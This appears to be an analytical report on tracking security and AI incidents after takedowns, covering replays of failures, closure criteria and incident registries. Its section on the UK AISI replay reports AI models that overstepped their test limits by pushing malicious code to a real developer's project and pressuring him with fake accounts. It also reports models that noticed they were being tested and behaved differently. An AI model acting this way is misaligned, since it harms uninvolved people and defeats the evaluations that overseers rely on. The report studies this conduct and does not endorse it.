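Twelve replication attempts never reproduced the reported failure. Seven involved destructive commands or cloud services, and their reports described little of what the agent had seen beforehand. Three required the agent to take a step that nothing in its task encouraged. In the last two, the model the team tried recognised the planted instructions as an attack and refused to follow them. A failed replication does not prove the report false, because the rebuilt situation may lack whatever caused the original failure.

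### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, also had an incident to replay. In July 2026, it was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. The model was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. Instead, it submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the test's limits in nine of 43 runs, and that AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

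That change addressed the test environment but not the model. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that they had put Mythos 5 back in the same situation in a simulation. They restored the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the developer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

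However, when the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. Asking a model what it would do therefore can't replace testing it on the task.

The team then ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, to see how often they would try to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved person's project:

| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted delivery |
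|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |

The rate rose with each of the three OpenAI models, so GPT-5.5's clean record poorly predicted how its successors would behave. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than the harm or the rules. A more capable model may overcome those obstacles.

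Clearer instructions reduced full attacks by GPT-6 Astra but did not eliminate them. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) added a line to the instructions stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. On the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early testing, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

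Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, but they also became much more likely to remark that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as intended). Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. A newer model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave worse in real work that does not look like one. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from noticing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

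A model that suspects a simulation may attack because it believes nobody real is involved, which can also make it look worse than it is. In its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra described the results it was getting as fabricated in 89 percent of runs, so its 32 percent result may overstate what it would do on the real internet. But that belief isn't a reliable excuse, because Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated in the original incident, and the target was a real person.

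### What a clean replay proves

A developer could replay an incident before closing it, to check whether the cause is fixed. How much a clean result proves depends on the number of runs. If a system causes harm with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent runs is

(1 − p)^n

With a true harm rate of 5 percent, three runs would all be clean with probability 0.95³, or about 86 percent. Three clean runs are therefore almost what one would expect from a system that still fails one time in 20. It takes 59 runs to bring the chance of a misleadingly clean result below 5 percent:

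| True harm rate | Chance that three runs are all clean | Runs needed to bring the chance of a clean result below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 14 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 |

Even 59 clean runs don't prove that a system is safe. A system that causes harm in 1 percent of runs would pass that test 55 percent of the time. If people used it for the same task 10,000 times a day, it would cause harm about 100 times a day.

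The calculation assumes that the harm rate is the same in every run, that one run's result does not affect another's, and that the check catches all harm. It also assumes that the replay resembles real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. If the model detects the test and behaves differently, more runs cannot correct the resulting error.

Repeating one scenario can also mislead. Suppose a model always fails in five of 100 possible situations and never in the other 95. Its average harm rate is 5 percent, but a developer who picked one situation at random and ran it 59 times would see no failures 95 percent of the time. Testing 59 randomly chosen situations would be much more likely to reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues found large differences between replications, which suggests this matters in practice.

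Before trusting a clean result, the developer should run the system that failed through the same replay. If that system also passes, the replay may be missing whatever caused the incident. If the old system fails repeatedly and the repaired one passes 59 varied runs, the developer has reasonable evidence that the repair works on the current model. OpenAI's results show that the developer must test the next model too. Increasing ROGUE-AI's three runs to 59 would raise the price of a full audit to about $11–$925, if cost is proportional to the number of runs.

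## When it is right to close an incident early

Searching mirrors, warning users and replaying failures all take time that responders could spend on newer incidents. They have to stop somewhere, and the takedown is a convenient place. The argument against stopping there has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An incident should stay open while foreseeable harm from it continues.
2. Copies of an artifact continue to cause harm after its takedown.
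3. Someone can find and reduce that harm at reasonable cost.
4. Therefore, a takedown alone does not justify closing the incident.

All three premises need qualifying. The conclusion survives, but sometimes a brief check after the takedown is enough to justify closing.

### Files that would stay open for ever

If incidents stayed open while any harm continued, almost none would close, because somebody might always have a copy of the removed material. Responders could then no longer use the "open" status to identify which incidents need their attention.

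Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) listed 23,730 malicious packages in *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild* and found that most releases had one download or none. If each package had its own open incident file, the few that reached many people would be hard to pick out.

Grouping related packages would help. Zhou and colleagues sorted 6,320 of the packages into 116 groups with similar code, so a registry could keep one file per group. Similar code does not prove that one attacker wrote all of it, but someone investigating one package would probably want to check the others in its group.

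The first premise needs the same two limits as the definition of premature closure: a threshold for harm and the option of handing the remaining work to someone else. If a company has to write down its threshold, outsiders can object to one that is too lenient.

### Downloads without victims

The second premise can fail because a download may not involve a victim. The security company Tenable published test packages on npm that nobody had any reason to use. Tenable's *Download pumping* reports that each new version still received about 136 to 158 downloads from mirrors, security scanners and other automated systems.

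Attackers take advantage of automated downloads by uploading many versions of a package. The malicious package ambar-src reached about 50,000 downloads after attackers uploaded 724 versions. That is about 69 downloads per version, half the rate of Tenable's unused test packages, so ambar-src may have had no real users. Downloads that continue after a malicious package is discovered could also be largely automated.

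Most of the real victims may also install a package before its takedown. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and for no more than 2.5 days where the removal time was known. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a similar review by William Woodruff, in which eight of ten attacks had a window of less than a week.

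However, these were documented attacks, several of them on popular packages that many people watch. Less prominent artifacts can last much longer. For example, the skill omnicogg stayed on ClawHub for about two months after it was disclosed. How long a package stays on its original registry doesn't show how long copies last elsewhere.

In 2025, attackers copied legitimate modules (packages for the programming language Go), added code that downloads malware, and published the results under their own GitHub accounts. Bae and Yagemann (2026), in *Beyond Takedown*, found 2,289 malicious versions by scanning the index of a public Google server, which keeps copies of modules so that programs still build if the originals disappear.

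The researchers had found 390 of the fakes both on GitHub and through Google's index. By June, 74 of these had disappeared from GitHub, but all 74 were still available from Google's server in July. Developers who already used one could have kept building their programs without seeing an error.

The paper also reports that Google's server had supplied at least 99.4 percent of the fakes whose GitHub repositories were gone. This is weaker evidence of survival because the team downloaded the fakes in July and checked GitHub in August, so some may have disappeared from GitHub after the download. Bae and Yagemann acknowledge that they don't know how many people the fakes harmed.

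A surviving copy of malware is a reason to check for continuing harm, but it doesn't prove that there is any. This argument for closing an incident early is much weaker for a dataset of private photographs, because the copy itself prolongs the violation.

Even if nobody installs a malicious package after its takedown, the passwords it stole remain a danger. In that case, responders should spend less time looking for copies of the package and more time contacting the people who installed it.

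### Copies that belong to other people

The owner of an artifact usually can't delete other people's copies, and even a registry has this problem. npm's *numeric precision matters*, an old blog post about download counts, explains that mirrors immediately copy each new package to dozens of servers outside npm's control. Holding one developer responsible for all those copies would be unfair and might discourage people from publishing useful work.

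But the third premise requires only that *someone* can reduce the harm, and the owner can often help by telling the right people. After Bae and Yagemann reported the fake Go modules, GitHub removed 684 malicious repositories and Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 module versions. The operators of the Tsinghua and Tencent mirrors also removed malicious packages after researchers reported them.

Finding the copies can be cheap. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a malware scanner that took an average of 34 seconds and $0.023 per package, so scanning 10,000 packages would cost about $230. A mirror operator who has a list of removed packages can look up their names instead of scanning.

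The premise is therefore strongest when a few cooperative operators hold many of the copies, and weakest when the copies are on private computers or belong to people who want to keep them, as with the deepfake models that Civitai's users archived. An incident owner who has warned the public and contacted the main hosts may have nothing useful left to do except read new reports.

### Notices that help people find copies

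Publicity can make an incident worse. Civitai's notice period, for example, gave archivists time to copy models before the site deleted them. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but it is a good reason to delete an artifact before announcing the deletion if people are likely to want it.

A notice published after a takedown can also lead people, including criminals, to the remaining copies. Zhou and colleagues took the names and versions of malicious packages from public reports and searched for them on 23 mirrors. Guo, Liu and colleagues used public advisories in the same way and recovered 4,547 versions that npm no longer served (*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, 2026).

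Some researchers limit what they publish for this reason. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reported 219 malicious packages to PyPI, withheld the details until PyPI had removed the packages, and only then contacted the mirrors. Bae and Yagemann altered the addresses and repository names in their paper so that they no longer work. This prevents readers from downloading the malware, but Go developers also can't use the paper to check whether they have installed it.

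How much to publish depends on who wants the artifact. Hardly anyone installs a password stealer on purpose, so an advisory that gives its exact name and version probably protects more people than it endangers. But someone looking for a deepfake model may use a published list of places that still have it, so responders can instead send that list privately to the companies hosting the copies.

In a 2023 collection of proposals on incident reporting, Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues warned that sharing an active security threat before it is fixed is dangerous. That is a reason to delay publication, so that responders can keep working in private, but not a reason to close the incident.

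### Samples that researchers need

Deleting every copy of a malicious package would make it harder to study. Zhou and colleagues could obtain only 9,141 of the 23,730 packages on their list, even after searching the mirrors. They had only names and versions for the other 14,589, or 61 percent. (The paper's abstract gives a slightly lower total of 23,425.) Security companies had often published reports on the missing packages without releasing the files.

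*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) identified 469 malicious packages but obtained at least one affected version of only 174. The share obtained ranged from none of the ten packages on Maven Central to 37 of 41 on RubyGems, the Ruby registry.

Old samples help defenders recognise new attacks, because attackers reuse their code. In Zhou and colleagues' data, attackers who released another version of a malicious package changed its name about 99 percent of the time but its code only 40 percent of the time. When they changed the code, they altered about four lines on average.

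Samples also let people correct mistakes. Guo and colleagues had three experts review 7,787 npm versions that other sources had labelled malicious. The experts rejected 1,367 (about 18 percent) as false positives. The review took about 287 hours of expert time and would have been impossible if every copy had disappeared.

A private archive would be enough, as with ClawHub's deleted skills, but someone has to answer researchers' requests. The 2020 paper describes its collection as free on GitHub, but Zhou and colleagues report that it was not public and that they had sent dozens of requests for access.

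The case for preservation is weaker for datasets of private photographs, since an archive would also prolong the violation. Researchers who need to identify copies can often keep the files' hashes instead.

### Lawsuits and silence

A company may also want to close an incident early because an open file could help people sue it. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, thinks liability is a major reason companies don't share incidents. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that the database was supposed to become part of a network in which companies and governments shared their own records. Eight years after work on the database began, this has not happened as McGregor hoped.

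Someone who sues for damages must prove harm, and an incident record describes harm. Courts can order a company to hand over these records during a lawsuit. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. Many companies therefore collect complaints, bug reports and model flaws without calling them incidents.

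McGregor's account is based on long experience rather than a measurement of how companies behave. It is consistent with what *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports about cyber insurance, where organisations have hidden investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

Silence also distorts what the public knows. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes disclosure as one of the stages an incident passes through before it reaches a public database. Dramatic, publicly visible failures are the most likely to reach one. A surviving copy on an obscure mirror is unlikely to attract attention unless someone who knows about it discloses it.

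Fear of lawsuits is a poor reason to close a file early, although it is a reason to write less down. A closed file can still be used as evidence, and if it shows that the company knew about continuing harm and stopped work anyway, it may be more damaging than an open one.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This could improve a company's next product without adding to its liability, but it would not help people who already have a copy of the faulty one unless the company also warned them.

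Legal protection could make companies more willing to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better with safe harbours, which shield those who report from some legal consequences. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would stop courts from using against a developer any materials created only to prepare its report. It would also create a duty to report and allow penalties of up to $2 million per violation.

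Aviation shows that mandatory reporting can coexist with protection for the people who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to EU rules that require reports of certain aviation incidents while removing identifying details and treating the people who report them non-punitively. But protecting a pilot who admits a mistake is easier than protecting an AI company from its customers' lawsuits. Protection that is too broad would leave victims without compensation.

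### A hypothetical month of monitoring

Suppose a registry has deleted a malicious package that several mirrors still offer. The figures here are invented. The remaining copies will be downloaded 200 times next month, and each infection will cost the victim $2,000. Another month of monitoring would cost $1,000 and prevent half of the downloads, because the responders would find copies and persuade the mirrors' operators to delete them.

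Let q be the share of downloads that infect a real user's computer. Then

expected harm without monitoring = 200 × q × $2,000 = $400,000 × q

harm prevented by monitoring = $200,000 × q

Monitoring prevents more harm than it costs if q is above 0.5 percent, or one infection per 200 downloads:

| Share of downloads that infect someone | Expected infections without monitoring | Expected harm | Harm prevented | Better choice |
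|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | $0 | $0 | Stop |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | $400 | $200 | Stop |
| 0.5% | 1 | $2,000 | $1,000 | Either |
| 5% | 10 | $20,000 | $10,000 | Continue |

The result depends mainly on q, because it is the hardest figure to estimate. Responders know roughly what their own time costs and can soon find out whether a mirror's operator answers emails. But they may have no idea whether 200 downloads represent 50 developers or none.

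Published estimates also measure downloads rather than infections. *IntelliRadar* (2024) estimates that identifying malicious packages on mirrors prevented an average of more than 100 potential downloads per package. For a given package, that might have prevented five infections if developers would have made five of those downloads, but none if scanners would have made them all.

Responders could compare the package's downloads with those of a harmless package that nobody uses, as Tenable's experiment suggests. The comparison would reveal many real users but could easily miss one or two, and in this example a single infection reaches the break-even point. The mirror's logs might be more useful, for instance if they show a company's computers repeatedly installing the package.

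Whether monitoring is worth paying for can also change from month to month. If q is 5 percent and downloads halve every month, monitoring prevents $10,000 of harm in the first month, $1,250 in the fourth and $625 in the fifth. The responders should pay for the first four months and then stop.

### Keeping the warning after the work ends

Responders who stop looking for copies should still leave the warning online. Keeping it up costs very little compared with the monthly expense of monitoring, and it can help someone who finds the package on an old computer years later.

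npm already does something like this. When it removes a malicious package, it puts a harmless placeholder in its place, with the version number "0.0.1-security". Guo and colleagues found 1,502 of these placeholders among the supposedly malicious versions they had collected, and had to filter them out. Software that reads such notices needs to distinguish them from the malware they replace.

A registry could label an incident "inactive" once nobody is searching for copies, as long as the warning stays up and someone still reads new reports. A new victim or a sudden rise in downloads would be a reason to resume work. If the registry deleted the warning, people with copies would be no better informed than those who still had MS-Celeb-1M after Microsoft withdrew it without mentioning the privacy concerns.

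A permanent warning about a deepfake model should leave out the name of the person depicted and the addresses of any remaining copies, because either could help someone find the model.

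## What durable incident tracking requires

A permanent warning helps people who find an old copy, but it doesn't show responders what anyone has checked since the takedown. For that they need a record that outlasts both the artifact and the people who first worked on the incident. It should have nine parts, each of which guards against a particular way that closures fail:

| Part of the record | What goes wrong without it |
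|---|---|
| A permanent incident number | News of a surviving copy starts a new event, as the OECD monitor's four-day limit encourages |
| An identifier for each artifact | A search for the npm package posthog-node misses the Java copy |
| Links to known copies and derivatives | The creators withdraw DukeMTMC but not the derivative that most researchers use |
| Separate statuses for the source, copies, installations, consequences and cause | "Resolved" may mean only that the source is gone |
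| A named owner for each status | Everyone assumes that someone else is warning users |
| The date of the last check | People rely on a search that is months out of date |
| Evidence for closure | An attacker can close the discussion, as happened with LiteLLM |
| Conditions for reopening | Nobody connects a new copy with the old incident |
| A lasting removal notice that software can read | A mirror can't tell malware from a harmless package that its author deleted |

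The incident number and the artifact identifiers have to be separate, because one incident can involve hundreds of artifacts. Each artifact's identifier should combine its name, version, location and file hash, since a name can pass to a new owner and an altered copy has a different hash.

Each of the five statuses could be open, inactive, closed or unknown. The "unknown" option is useful because people may read an empty field as good news. Responders could close their own case once every item is either closed or assigned to an owner who has accepted the remaining work. Unknown items would count as open.

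The record should give the date of the last check, because a search that found no copies in November can't rule out an upload in December. It should also describe the search, because "no copies found" means less if someone looked only for the original name. Other evidence for closure could include replies from mirror operators, or the results of a replay and the number of runs.

Conditions for reopening an incident work best when they are specific. On February 3, 2026, ClawHub removed "clawhub", a malicious skill that posed as the official tool for managing skills. According to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, a variant called "clawdhub1" was still active and had nearly 100 installations. A condition such as "any new skill that poses as ClawHub's own tool" would have covered the variant, while "any new information" would have been too vague to guide a search.

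The removal notice should appear both at the artifact's old address, where people look, and in a separate public file, which would survive if the registry deleted the page. For software, the notice should include the artifact's identifier, the date of withdrawal and a reason from a fixed list. A mirror could then automatically delete its copy if the reason were "malware" but keep it if the reason were "replaced by a newer version". For people, the notice should also include a sentence or two on what to do about copies they have installed.

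### Four existing systems

Four public systems already keep parts of such a record. OSV publishes records of malicious packages from a collection run by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor cover harm from AI in general. The Agent Incident Registry, a catalogue from the security company Enkrypt AI, covers only AI agents, and its first version dates from September 2026.

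In this table, "no" means published records and descriptions of the system show no such feature. The OSV column describes OSV's record of the Java copy of posthog-node.

| Part of the record | OSV and OpenSSF | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent number | Yes | Yes | Partly: later news may start a new event | Yes |
| Artifact identifiers | Yes: package address and version | No | No | No: one record can cover many artifacts |
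| Links to copies | No | No, though it can group similar failures | No | No |
| Five separate statuses | No | No | No | No, but it has a field for remedies |
| Owner for each status | No | No | No | No |
| Date of last check | No: only when the record was published and modified | No | No | No: only when the registry was updated |
| Evidence for closure | No | Only if a news report covers it | Only if a news report covers it | No: its evidence concerns the original event |
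| Conditions for reopening | No | No | No | No, but it has rules for recording later events |
| Machine-readable removal notice | Partly: it identifies the malware but not whether anyone removed it | No | No | No |

None of the four appears to track copies after a takedown, which is understandable because they serve other purposes. Software uses OSV to check for bad packages, and people use the other three to learn from failures.

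OSV is the most useful of the four to a mirror. Google's open-source security team supplied the information for the Java record, OpenSSF's collection holds the file, and OSV offers it in a format that scanners can read, so a mirror could compare its files with these records every day. But the Java record doesn't link to the npm package that the copy came from.

The AI Incident Database depends on people who submit reports, mostly from the news. By September 2024 it had more than 750 incidents, and 96 named people had contributed, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). Anyone can download the whole database, and researchers and policymakers use it. An incident can have several reports, so editors could attach news of a copy that survived a takedown to the original entry, but only if someone noticed the copy and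 submitted a report.

The database's editors have also proposed recording "variants", which are incidents with the same cause, the same AI system and similar harm. Recording them could help people notice a failure that keeps happening, but a surviving copy that hasn't harmed anyone yet would not count as a variant.

Paeth and colleagues explain why the end of an incident can be hard to date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care. The harm continued after officials stopped using the algorithm, so a single end date would mislead. Separate statuses for the source and the consequences would let an editor record that the algorithm was no longer in use while the harm was ongoing.

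The OECD's monitor uses AI to summarize news articles, so a surviving copy that never makes the news is unlikely to appear in it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) classifies the event as an incident because the company and its customers lost data. Another entry, OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026), concerns a company's research into risks that could lead to future breaches. Both entries carry a notice that they don't represent the OECD's official views, so a responder can't treat them as official findings.

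The Agent Incident Registry uses a wider range of sources, including security advisories and court records, and invites the public to send more through *Submit an incident*. The registry is meant for security teams, researchers, standards bodies, regulators, insurers and journalists, who can export its records as data files.

Public sources may still lack the information responders need to close the item that tracks an incident's cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing reporting is not enough to understand agents' failures, and that structured information such as users' prompts could help. Usually only the developer or the company using the agent has this information.

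### Sources, merged records and corrections

Of the four systems, the Agent Incident Registry has the most detailed published rules for deciding what goes into a record. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, describe how they searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 possible records. They looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, sources, quotations, dates and titles, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. (AIR Security, which counted 487 TrojanPony repositories, is a different organisation, and the matching figure is a coincidence.)

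The registry lists which candidates went into which record, so outsiders can check mergers and object to them. It never reuses a number, and if a record is renamed, the old link redirects to the new name. These rules would also suit a record of copies, because responders may first treat two uploads as unrelated and later find that they belong together.

Another of the registry's rules gives each campaign one record, however many artifacts it involves, so the totals are a poor measure of how many copies exist. A skill with one copy counts the same as a skill with 400. If criminals later exploit a vulnerability that already has a record, the exploitation gets its own record only if it has a separate source and raises a separate question of actual harm.

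Each record needs at least one source that the curators have retrieved and an exact quotation that shows the event happened. Kumar and colleagues put 52 leads without retrievable support in a separate list and left them out of their statistics. They rated 457 of the 487 records as high-confidence. The other 30 rely on secondary reports.

A quotation proves that a source made a claim, but the claim may still be wrong. Wang and colleagues, for example, had to correct 76 of their 253 records. A company's statement that it has "resolved" the problem would be weak evidence for closing an incident. A dated search that someone else can repeat would be much better.

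Corrections are the registry's weakest point. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the original labels, so the check was not independent. Kumar and colleagues planned a correction process independent of their employer, but it was not running in September 2026. The employer sells security products for agents, so a company that disputes its record may have to persuade a firm with a commercial interest in the subject.

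The registry's permanence also depends on Enkrypt AI. The registry's suggested citation links use a hosting company's domain and would stop working if nobody maintained them. Enkrypt AI currently reserves all rights to the data, but it promises a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code whose attached web address can change. It also promises an open licence, which would let libraries and other databases legally keep copies.

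### A procedure for withdrawing datasets

Luccioni, Corry and colleagues proposed a fuller procedure in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2022), four years before the registry appeared. They presented it at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They use "deprecation" broadly, to include deleting a dataset as well as advising people not to use it.

A study of six well-known datasets that their creators had withdrawn or altered found little consistency. The website of MegaFace, a face dataset, attributed its withdrawal partly to the burden of maintenance, shortly after a *New York Times* investigation suggested that the dataset might break a privacy law. Someone uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to Academic Torrents less than two months after Microsoft withdrew it.

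The framework combines a report on each withdrawal with a DOI for the dataset and a central public list. The report has six parts:

- the reasons for the withdrawal and its likely effects
- a plan for restricting access, telling people and dealing with derivatives
- a way to appeal
- a timeline
- rules for anyone who may still use the data, such as auditors
- a publication check, in which conferences require authors to confirm that they have not used withdrawn datasets without permission

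Luccioni and colleagues illustrate this with FaceFeels, an invented dataset of six million faces. Its creators email everyone who downloaded it and ask another website to replace its copy with a notice. They can email the downloaders only because they collected an address before each download. Creators who allow anonymous downloads would have nobody to write to, so they have to start collecting addresses before anything goes wrong.

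The example also allows 30 days between the announcement and the removal. That is reasonable if researchers need time to change their plans, but a mistake for material that people want to hoard, as Civitai's notice period showed. The framework lets creators act faster when the harm is urgent.

The report covers the reasons, derivatives, contact person and notice from the nine-part record well, but it does not call for repeated checks on copies or set conditions for reopening. Peng and colleagues address this gap more directly by calling for "stewardship", which means looking after a dataset throughout its life, with responsibility shared among its creators, the researchers who use it and the conferences that publish their work. A report written on the day of withdrawal isn't enough for this, because most derivatives may appear later.

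People who hold copies of a dataset also need to hear about changes to it. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates*, a blog post prompted by the Princeton team's findings, calls change notification "a missing piece of our data infrastructure". It points to Crossmark, a service that highlights corrections and retractions of published papers, and to product recalls. A similar service for datasets could alert everyone who maintains a mirror or derivative.

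A small version of this kind of tracking already existed in 2022. Papers With Code, a website that catalogued AI research, marked MS-Celeb-1M as withdrawn, and the label spread to other collections, including Google Dataset Search. People could still download the data elsewhere, but anyone who found it through those sites could see the label.

Conferences and hosting sites have adopted only parts of the framework. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tells authors in its ethics guidelines not to use datasets that their creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them. Hugging Face offers DOIs for datasets. Luccioni and colleagues cited research finding that only about 3 percent of computer vision datasets had one. It is unclear how consistently reviewers enforce the NeurIPS rule, or whether any list of withdrawn datasets covers the whole field.

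### Estimating the copies that nobody has found

A record can link only to copies that someone has found. If two teams search independently, the overlap between their results gives an estimate of how many copies both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

Suppose one team finds n₁ copies, another finds n₂, and m copies are on both lists. The estimated total is

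N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If the teams find 60 and 50 copies, with 30 in common, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together they have found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different copies, so about 20 remain unseen.

The second team found 30 of the first team's 60 copies, or half. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 50 copies are half of the total, so there are about 100 copies in total.

The estimate is rough even when the searches are independent. With 100 copies and searches of this size, chance could easily produce an overlap of 25 or 35 instead of 30. The estimated number of unseen copies would be 35 with an overlap of 25, but only 11 with an overlap of 35.

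Dependent searches cause a bigger problem. Suppose both teams search for the skill's original name. Of the 100 copies that kept it, one team might find 60 and the other 50, with 30 in common, and they would again estimate a total of 100. If another 100 copies have new names, the true total is 200 and the teams have missed 120 copies instead of 20, but their results would not reveal the mistake.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team searches mainly GitHub and the other mainly skill catalogues, they may have only ten copies in common. The formula would then give a total of 300, even if the teams had found nearly everything. If they have no copies in common, the formula gives no estimate.

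It helps if the two teams use different methods, so one could search by name while the other compares file contents. Both might still miss copies that someone has renamed and rewritten. When the searches are likely to miss the same copies, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum. The teams also need to use the same rule for what counts as a copy and search at about the same time, because uploads and deletions between the searches would distort the overlap.

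The 115 duplicates in the Agent Incident Registry can't be used to correct its totals for incidents that nobody disclosed or found. Kumar and colleagues point out that the registry's sources were neither independent nor randomly chosen, so the overlap between them doesn't show how many incidents are missing.

### A sample record for TrojanPony

TrojanPony shows how much of a record responders could fill in from public sources. The table gives the five statuses as of early December 2026:

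| Item | Status | What is known | Last known check | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Closed for the original account | The account is gone | November 26 | Unknown |
| Copies | Open | 487 repositories, and a listing on skills.sh | November 26 for the repositories, November 29 for the listing | Unknown |
| Installations | Unknown | Nobody has published a count | None | Unknown |
| Consequences | Open | Victims have advice on cleaning their computers and replacing passwords, but their number is unknown | None | Unknown |
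| Cause | Open | Three scanners passed a fake skill | November 29 | Unknown |

An unknown owner may mean that nobody has taken on the work or that someone is doing it unannounced. GitHub could deal with the repositories and Vercel with the listing, but that doesn't mean either has agreed to. Closing this incident would be premature unless owners come forward for the four unfinished items.

The incident number is also blank. The September version of the Agent Incident Registry predates AIR Security's report, and ThreatRoundup notes that TrojanPony has no CVE, the standard number for a software vulnerability. The lack of a CVE is expected because the fake skills are malware, not a flaw in a product.

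The artifact identifiers are easier to fill in. ThreatRoundup names several fake skills, including ponytail-improved and agents-council, and publishes file hashes, which could help responders find exact copies. According to IT之家, nobody had submitted the files to VirusTotal before AIR Security's report, so a hash search there would have found nothing.

*TrojanPony Campaign Uses Notepad++ Updater to Spread MopsStealer* (Ahmed, 2026) repeats AIR Security's count of 487 copies. If someone treated this news report as a second search, the formula would give 487 × 487 / 487 = 487, with no unseen copies. That estimate would be meaningless because the two lists are the same.

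Even the published breakdowns differ slightly. OchtendKrant's *A counterfeit Claude Code skill behaves like the original* (2026), which Claude compiled from press reports, counts 50 repositories for the fake game, while IT之家 counts 51. The lower count probably leaves out the original repository that was forked. A record with an identifier for each repository would resolve such discrepancies.

No evidence yet supports closing the incident. Reasonable evidence would be two separate searches that found no working copies, along with confirmation that the attacker no longer held the malware's control servers and backup addresses. The record could then list two conditions for reopening: a new upload of any of the known files, or renewed activity at one of those addresses. It is unknown whether GitHub has left a machine-readable removal notice for the deleted account.

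### Who could pay for and enforce the work

Much of the current tracking comes from security companies, which publish their findings partly to attract customers. The public gets this tracking for free, but the companies have little reason to keep checking an incident once the publicity fades. Volunteers have a similar problem. Wei and Heim found that independent incident databases lack support from industry and government, and that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society.

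A public body is the most natural funder of the incident numbers, the central record and the removal notices, because they benefit everyone who runs a mirror or installs a skill, and charging for them would discourage people from checking. Responsible companies would benefit too. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, McGregor, the AI Incident Database's founder, argues that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for the harm that the least responsible one causes.

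Asking companies to take part may not be enough. Wei and Heim describe an American system that lets railway workers report near misses confidentially. It copied a successful aviation system that has received more than two million reports since 1975, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. AI developers compete more intensely than airlines do over information about their products, so they may decline to join, as most railway companies did.

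Compulsory reporting has had measurable effects outside AI. Wei and Heim cite a study in which complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 percent when US states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. Where states closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent. An AI incident rule that let companies count a takedown as closure would leave a similar loophole.

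The body that keeps the record should probably not also issue fines. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and punishment, because people who fear a penalty report less. In aviation, NASA collects the confidential reports and has no power over airlines. A regulator could still require companies to report truthfully to a record run by a separate agency.

Registries can do the most with the least effort because they already know what they have removed and when. They could keep a notice at the old address, publish the same information as a data file, and require outside catalogues that use their data to drop withdrawn artifacts. ClawHub could also warn users directly, since its command-line tool already records which version of a skill a user has installed and could compare that record with the removal notices. This would not help people who installed a skill from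 a GitHub link.

Registries still need to look for new versions of old attacks, since scanners can miss them, as Unit 42 found on ClawHub.

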